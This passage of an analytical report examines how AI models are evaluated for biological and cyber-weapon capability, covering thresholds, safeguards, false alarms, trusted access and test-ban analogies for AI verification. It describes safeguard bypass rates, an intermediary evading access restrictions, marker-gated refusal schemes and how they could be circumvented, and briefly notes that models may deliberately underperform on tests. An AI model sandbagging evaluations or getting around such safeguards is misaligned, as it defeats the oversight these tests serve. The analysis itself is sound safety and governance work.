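The thresholds concern the last of these, but most tests measure the other two. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, says that the information needed for a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. More questions of the same kind would therefore measure the dual-use capability more precisely but would not show whether a user could complete the prohibited task.

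### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. A typical question describes the virus, the cells and the conditions, and the test-taker must identify the most likely problem. Virologists with doctorates scored 22.1 per cent on average in their own areas, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (April 2025). By May 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

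The expert virologists answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly but can still grow viruses, so laboratory work must depend on much that the test leaves out. A model that scores more than twice as high has more of the knowledge the test covers, but not necessarily more of whatever else the work requires.

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether language models help beginners with biology, one using computer-based tasks and the other using laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems with or without access to language models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone.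 The laboratory tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Physical laboratory |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure | Accuracy of answers | Completion of three core tasks |
| Result with models, relative to internet only | 4.16 times as high | 0.79 times as high |
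| 95 per cent confidence interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

In the laboratory, 4 of 77 participants with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The sequence was growing human cells, assembling two plasmids (small rings of DNA) and producing a virus from other plasmids that the laboratory supplied. Both studies used models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the results differ so much.

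Part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the two organisations concluded from the frequent errors that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

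Novices may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in computer-based tasks, where models alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, about half what the latest models score alone.

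The trial is weak evidence that models make no difference, because so few people succeeded. If one success had moved from the internet group to the model group, the model group would have had the higher success rate, at 6.5 per cent against 5.3 per cent. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the observed rate of 6.6 per cent, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent.

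Results for the individual steps were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. In the later tasks, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model chosen after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore plausible, and a large one unlikely, for these models and participants.

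Even a large benefit would not have shown that the models could help someone make a weapon. Participants produced an adeno-associated virus, a type used in gene therapy, and the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials. They also did the tasks separately, not as one project from start to finish. The trial is closer to the prohibited task than a set of questions is, but it still measures a dual-use capability.

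The trial also provides little evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, became available to participants only in August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. According to the METR post, whose author helped run the trial, the project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. An increase of 15 percentage points in the success rate, from 6.6 to 21.6 per cent, would nearly quadruple the odds of success. A future trial of the same size would probably detect this, since this one had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

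### A "High" rating without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold. It called this approach precautionary and took it again with its GPT-5 reasoning model the next month.

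The system received its High rating without a clear jump in test scores. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post by the maintainer of a website on companies' safety claims, describes the system's performance as similar to that of earlier models such as o3. A High rating can therefore mean either that tests demonstrated a dangerous capability or that they did not rule one out. Counting High ratings as confirmed dangers overstates what the tests found, though rating the system High as a precaution may still have been sensible.

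Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it deployed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

In 2026 Anthropic divided chemical and biological risk into two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, which differ in who receives the help and what kind of weapon results. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the definition of CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the current wording of CB-2.

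| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Known | Novel |
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon |

The division matters because evidence about one threshold is of little use in judging the other. A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1, but a model could fail to help novices in a laboratory and still be useful to experts, who can recognise its mistakes. According to the METR post, trials with expert teams will probably be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

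Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Some decisions depend on comparison with earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Such comparisons avoid a full investigation of every release, but if Anthropic had underestimated the earlier model, it would repeat the error with the new one.

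The wording of a threshold can also decide the result. CB-2 originally concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but the new version seems harder to meet, because a model can help a capable team a great deal without replacing its best specialists. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 assessment judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although the company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

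Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no answers. According to *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. The first model it assessed this way, Claude Mythos Preview, scored at or near the maximum on many tests, so the conclusion depended partly on judgement.

### Finding software flaws for defence and attack

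In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same discovery. An attacker can use a flaw in a web browser to take over a computer, and the browser's maker can use knowledge of the flaw to fix it. A defender may need to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to show how serious it is. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks. The owner's permission makes this work lawful, but a score for technical success doesn't measure permission.

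The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

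AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 successes is weak evidence that one model is better, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more informative because it shows that the model can do the whole task at least some of the time.

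These results come closer to a prohibited task than the virology questions because the model carries out the attack instead of describing it. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access already gained and faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI describes cyber capabilities as dual-use and notes that defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws.

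The best models now solve nearly all of AISI's shorter tasks. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep its results comparable over time, even though this makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It is therefore developing harder tests with active defences, which should also show more about models' ability to attack a real organisation.

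### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show how stronger evidence can turn a precautionary judgement into a positive one. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

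On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

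Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the score might partly reflect memory, because some of these flaws might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which demonstrated an offensive capability but also helped defenders, because OpenAI began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers.

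Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra combined several previously unknown flaws to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. This is much stronger evidence than a score on prepared questions, because the flaws and the software were real. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so the rating still involves some extrapolation.

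A biology evaluation cannot reach the same certainty by this method, because a tester can safely run a real exploit on an isolated computer but cannot ask a novice working with a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Biological ratings are therefore likely to remain precautionary for longer.

### How often safeguards stop legitimate work

After a model is rated High or Critical, its developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, which are programs that block suspicious requests and answers. These can also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop defensive security work, and even tasks that seem unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but in software that uses the model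 directly, the task stops.

OpenAI expects more of this friction at first than it ultimately intends, but its announcement gives no rate for false alarms. The announcement does report that, in tests with requests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and let 8.5 per cent through, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The refusal rate alone can't show how well the safeguards distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

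Even a low false alarm rate can affect many people. As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million biology requests a day, 100 of them from people trying to make a weapon. A classifier that blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the others would block 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. More than 98 per cent of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

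An average over all users can hide the effect on specialists. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of all requests, most users will hardly notice. But if all those blocks fall on biology, and biology makes up 1 per cent of requests, the classifier will block one biology request in ten. To be useful, a false alarm rate therefore has to be measured on the kind of work that most resembles misuse.

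Safeguards can also block too little. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the safeguards. This figure reflects participants' own impressions of models from 2025. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their result measures what the models could contribute, not what the public versions would have allowed.

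Some cases are hard to label as correct blocks or false alarms. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic's classifier blocked it in May 2026. The company acknowledged that such research can help develop vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the request was especially worrying because of a link to a military research institute that the scientific text alone would not have revealed.

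### Trusted access for verified users

When the same request can be legitimate or harmful, a developer can look at who is asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities unavailable to others. The companies also monitor account activity.

OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security capabilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This lets OpenAI set different limits for different users instead of one limit that is too strict for defenders and too loose for attackers.

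A similar arrangement is developing in biology, where the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Google DeepMind will also work with the lab and intends to provide trusted access to its most advanced models.

Vetting can also fail. A student or small company without the backing of a well-known institution may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose, while a state laboratory with excellent credentials may have a harmful purpose. In the chikungunya case, the user reached Claude through an intermediary that got around regional restrictions and passed rejected requests to less restrictive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities.

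Giving a user access only to weaker models can limit the harm when the user's purpose is unclear. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked the researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones gave only limited help. But the same restriction would also have denied the more capable models' help to a legitimate scientist studying which strains might cause a pandemic.

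### The dispute over precaution

Supporters of precaution argue that waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. According to the METR post, safeguards take months to develop, so a company that starts after a trial finds a danger will be too late. Using safeguards early also gives the company time to reduce false alarms.

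Biosecurity experts who test chatbots have reported worrying answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one offered dangerous information he hadn't thought to ask for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies replied that such answers reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm. The laboratory trial gives that reply some support for mid-2025 models, but it didn't test what a trained biologist could do with the same answers.

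Critics fear that tighter limits will slow medical research, including the search for new drugs. Brian Hie of Stanford has used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but these versions could also create new toxins. A restriction that prevented the toxins could easily prevent the proteins too.

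Others question how large the danger is. According to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited, though he expects this could change with models built for biology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, points out that few people want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise. The disagreement is largely about how much of that expertise a model can supply.

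The case for precaution is strongest when a release can't be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten or loosen the safeguards in response to trial results. The METR post suggests that a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a few months in that situation, if misuse is unlikely. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't add safeguards to the copies later, so it needs better evidence before the release.

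## How far the xenon methods apply to AI evaluation

Several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI draw on the test-ban treaty's sensor network and institutions, but not on its methods for interpreting ambiguous detections. Those methods apply only partly to AI, mainly because a xenon detection has one true source, while a single AI model can serve both a lawful and a prohibited purpose.

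### Proposals that draw on the test-ban treaty

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The paper proposes an AI inspectorate organised like the one for chemical weapons, with a monitoring system partly modelled on the CTBTO's. A permanent network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspectors would visit sites where the data looked anomalous.

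They name dual use as one of three points where the comparison with arms control fails. Sarin has no civilian use, but one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. The contrast with sarin is fair, but xenon is much closer to the AI case. Detecting xenon-133 doesn't show a violation either, and analysts have had to work with that ambiguity since the first trials of the equipment.

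Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats test bans as one of three nuclear precedents and reports that the IMS has had no known major failures. This is limited evidence of reliability, because a missed test becomes a known failure only if someone discovers it later. Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips, but that optimism is based on inspecting hardware rather than interpreting test scores.

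*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a political lesson from the test-ban talks of early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. An evaluator who sets a threshold for an AI test faces a similar choice, because no measurement can determine how many missed dangers are tolerable.

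The test-ban treaty is a minor model in this literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found frequent discussion of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doesn't mention the test-ban treaty. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the reason it fails is informative. The five comparisons in the table should be read that way, as arguments by analogy rather than published evaluation methods.

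| Xenon method | Possible AI counterpart | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from a station's own history | Threshold from the scores of comparable models | A public institute that tests many models the same way |
| Isotope ratios | Scores on paired benign and prohibited tasks | An institute with secret tasks and access to models without safeguards |
| Stack data | Declared training, purpose and access | Developers, with inspectors checking their records |
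| Lower xenon releases | Hazardous text removed from training data | Developers, with outside evaluators testing the result |
| Levels followed by analyst review | Automatic flags followed by expert review | Evaluators first, then specialists in biology or security |

### A baseline of comparable models

An evaluator could apply the IDC's Level C formula, the median plus three times the distance between the quartiles, to the scores of all comparable models from the past year. The scores below are invented.

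| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of nine models (%) | 30, 33, 35, 38, 40, 44, 47, 50, 54 | 50, 58, 62, 68, 74, 79, 84, 90, 95 |
| Lower quartile | 35 | 62 |
| Median | 40 | 74 |
| Upper quartile | 47 | 84 |
| Threshold | 40 + 3 × 12 = 76 | 74 + 3 × 22 = 140 |

After the first year, a new model that scored 70 per cent would count as typical, although it beat the best earlier model by 16 points. After the second year, no model could count as unusual, because a score can't exceed 100 per cent. Rapid progress widens the spread between the scores of old and new models, and the formula multiplies that spread by three. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a year's history may well mix two generations.

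The evaluator could instead fit a trend and flag any model far above it. This would identify a developer that had made a sudden advance, which is worth knowing, but it wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous. A typical xenon reading usually has a harmless explanation, because the plants behind it are lawful however much they release. A typical AI score doesn't imply that a model is harmless, because every model in the comparison group might be able to guide a user to a weapon.

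Judging danger therefore requires a reference that doesn't change as the models change, such as what novices can do without AI. The baseline is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, as long as the evaluator gives them all the same tools and time.

### Paired tasks in place of isotope ratios

Dilution cancels out in an isotope ratio, and general competence might similarly cancel out in a ratio of test scores. Evaluators could write tasks in pairs, one benign and one prohibited, that demand similar reasoning and tools. In security, the benign task might be to find and repair a flaw in a network with its owner's permission. The prohibited task might be to use a comparable flaw to take over a simulated defended network unnoticed.

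The ratio of the two success rates would show how far the model's competence extends to the prohibited task. These results are again invented:

| Model | Benign tasks | Prohibited tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 76% | 0.95 |
| C | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |

Models A and B score the same on the benign tasks, but their ratios differ. B and C have the same ratio, although B completes four times as many prohibited tasks. A xenon ratio can be incriminating at any concentration because the treaty bans explosions of every size. For an AI model, the number of prohibited tasks completed also matters, so the evaluator has to consider the prohibited score as well as the ratio.

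A bigger problem is that AI evaluation has no equivalent of the fission yields and half-lives from which analysts calculate isotope ratios, so no theory gives the ratio that a harmless model should have. If the testers make the prohibited tasks a little harder, every model's ratio falls. If two tasks need the same skill, the ratio will be close to 1 for every competent model and won't distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones. Paired tasks can help only when the prohibited task needs an extra skill, such as avoiding detection, so the result depends largely on which pairs the testers choose.

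Small samples add uncertainty, as weak plumes do to isotope ratios. If a model completes 16 of 20 benign tasks and 8 of 20 prohibited ones, the ratio of prohibited to benign completions is 0.5, but its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 if the results are independent. The tasks would also have to stay secret to prevent misuse and to keep them out of later training data.

Safeguards can distort the ratio further. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to answer hazardous questions when its reply begins with a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software can put the marker there but users can't, and pasting it into a question results in a refusal. An evaluator with ordinary access would record few prohibited successes and a low ratio, even though the model still had the knowledge. To measure the capability, the evaluator would need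 the developer to reveal the marker and switch it on.

### Checking declarations against records

A developer could declare a model's computing power, training data, purpose and permitted users, much as an isotope plant supplies stack data. An evaluator could then predict the model's score from the declared training. If the model scored far higher than predicted, the developer might have left some training out of the declaration.

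In AI evaluation, the counterpart of the dilution factor is the relation between computing power and capability. Analysts can recalculate the dilution factor for each sample from recorded winds. The relation for AI changes whenever someone finds a better training method, and there is no equivalent of a weather record for methods that developers keep secret. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms could let a training run within the limit produce a result the limit was meant to prevent. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing longer on each answer, without new training. An unexpectedly high score may therefore reflect only a better method.

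The declarations themselves need checking, and here there has been more work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what the developer said it was, and confirming that there was no undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
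- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Inspectors also need to know that they are testing the right model, since a developer could submit a weaker one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) that the evaluation be run in a protected part of the hardware. This could confirm that the tested model is the one the developer trained or deployed. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust.

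Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

A declared purpose is harder to verify than any of this, because no instrument can measure what a developer intends. Even a truthful declaration would rule out less than stack data do. If a known plant accounts for all the xenon in a sample, little reason for suspicion remains, but a truthful statement that a model is for vaccine research doesn't make the model any less useful to an attacker who gains access to it. Records of who has access are closer to stack data, because they show where the capability can go.

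Such records are sensitive, as release records are for isotope producers. Daley warns that even summary reports, collected over time, could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. States that fear this restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and prompts demands for more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from other secrets and the inspected party can check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

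### Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

A plant can reduce the xenon problem by releasing less of the gas, and an AI developer can try something similar by removing hazardous text from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total training computation and was about as good as existing safeguards at keeping the models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

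The filtering was also much harder to undo. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The result matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't prevent users from retraining them.

The computing cost of filtering seems modest. If training a model cost $100 million, all of it for computing, filtering would add less than $1 million. But that figure doesn't include the loss to customers, who want some of the hazardous knowledge that filtering removes. A model that knows less about dangerous viruses is less useful to people developing vaccines against them. Isotope plants don't have this problem because xenon is waste, so a plant that captures all of it can sell exactly the same molybdenum.

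Users can also bypass the filter. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models could still use harmful knowledge supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search the scientific literature might recover part of what the developer removed. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, complemented the filter. The experiments don't show how well filtering would work for much larger models, which may be better at inferring missing facts from what they know.

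*Mark, Don't Erase* avoids the loss to legitimate researchers by keeping the knowledge and controlling access to it. This is closer to an isotope plant storing its xenon behind a valve than to not producing it. The paper acknowledges the risk if someone gets around the control, and recommends the method only as one layer of protection. The method offers little protection for a downloadable model, because whoever runs the software can insert the marker that gives access.

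Filtering hazardous text out of the training data makes a later test easier to interpret. If inspectors had confirmed that a developer removed this text, a high score on hazardous tasks would be surprising and worth investigating, much as a small amount of xenon is at a station where the air is normally clean.

### Automatic flags and expert review

An AI inspectorate could use quick automatic tests to choose models for expert review, much as the IDC's levels help analysts choose samples. How useful the flags are depends heavily on how many of the models are dangerous. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest.

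| | Cross the line | Do not cross it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 flags, or 19 per cent, are correct. The test is much better at clearing models, since only about one in 150 unflagged models is dangerous.

Baker describes a similar two-stage strategy for finding secret nuclear facilities, in which inspectors use cheap methods with many false positives to choose suspects, then investigate them with more reliable, expensive ones. Suppose expert reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the dangerous models that reach them and clear 90 per cent of the harmless ones. They would confirm about 40 dangerous and 19 harmless models, so 68 per cent of their confirmations would be correct. However, the number of dangerous models missed would nearly double, from 5 to between 9 and 10. The calculation assumes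 that the two stages make independent errors. If the experts rely on the same kind of questions as the automatic test, they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

Expert review can also be expensive. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, so 235 such trials would cost about $450 million. Staff would also be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

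As models improved and more of them crossed the line, a larger share of flags would be correct, even if the test's error rates stayed the same. About 4 per cent of flags would be correct if 1 per cent of models crossed the line, and 82 per cent if half did. Xenon analysts can assume that explosions are very rare, but AI evaluators have no comparably stable rate to assume.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, instead of relying on accusations by states, because states seldom demand an inspection of a country with a powerful protector. But at the error rates in the example, four out of five automatic inspections would be of compliant developers. The actual error rate could be higher or lower, since their trigger would use computing data instead of test scores. The IDC avoids the problem by leaving the judgement to governments.

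AI evaluators can test the same model again, an advantage over xenon analysts, whose samples decay. They can also create known cases, which resembles adding simulated explosion xenon to real samples. For example, *Deep Ignorance* comes with models trained with and without filtering, and an evaluator could check whether a proposed test tells them apart.

### Where the physics has no counterpart

Radioactive xenon decays at a known rate whoever measures it, but an AI model's score depends on how the testers phrase the task, which tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. Two teams can therefore get different results from the same model without either making an error. A new tool can make an old model more capable, so a favourable result may not stay valid for long. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

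Most of the xenon from an explosion disappears within weeks, whereas a capability lasts as long as someone has a copy of the model. Evaluators therefore have more time to find it, but a late discovery may be of little use. Daley notes that if monitors detect a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they learn that it happened, but too late for the detection to serve as a warning.

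The hardest difference to overcome is that an isotope plant and a bomb are separate sources, whereas the same AI model can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Even when an analyst can't tell which source produced a xenon sample, there is a correct answer that better data might reveal. No improvement in testing an AI model would show whether a capability is for research or for attack, because that depends on who uses it and for what.

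### What an agreement would have to prohibit

Radioactive xenon is useful evidence because the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions, which produce it. Whether an AI test score would be evidence of a violation depends on what an agreement prohibits.

If a rule prohibited a capability, a high score could be direct evidence of a violation. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. Nobody would have to ask what the model was for, but the rule would also deny the model to people who defend networks and give developers a reason to lower the benchmark score without removing the ability. Baker and colleagues caution that showing a model scores below a limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the actual danger.

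A ban on the most powerful systems would raise the same question of definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid states to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence by any means. An evaluation score could support an accusation of a breach only if states had agreed which abilities count as superintelligence. The draft therefore also bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence.

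If an agreement prohibited only harmful uses, such as attacks on hospital computers, an evaluation score would show that a model could have been involved. Investigators would need access records or traces on the attacked computers to show that it was.

A limit on training is the closest parallel to the test ban, because a large training run is an event that uses many chips and a lot of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting the scale of training and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe applications. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training runs of fewer than 10²² calculations would need no approval. The Executive Council of an international agency could allow exceptions for larger runs by a two-thirds vote, including for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An unexpectedly capable model might then be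 a sign of a prohibited run, as xenon can be a sign of a nuclear explosion, but a better training method could also produce such a model.

The dual-use problem would return when the council had to decide which purposes deserved an exception. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would allow limits on the speed of connections between chips to make the two easier to tell apart. Such limits would act at the source, like reducing xenon releases at a plant. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, even a supporter of such a treaty acknowledges how hard it is to distinguish benign from dangerous AI activity.

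An agreement could instead use the test to decide what a developer must do next. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and reduce any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. A developer would then violate the agreement by skipping the test or deploying without the required safeguards, but not by getting a high score. A test whose flags were correct only 19 per cent of the time might be acceptable if a flag led to a few weeks of restricted access and further testing, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag led to sanctions or the permanent loss of a useful medical tool.
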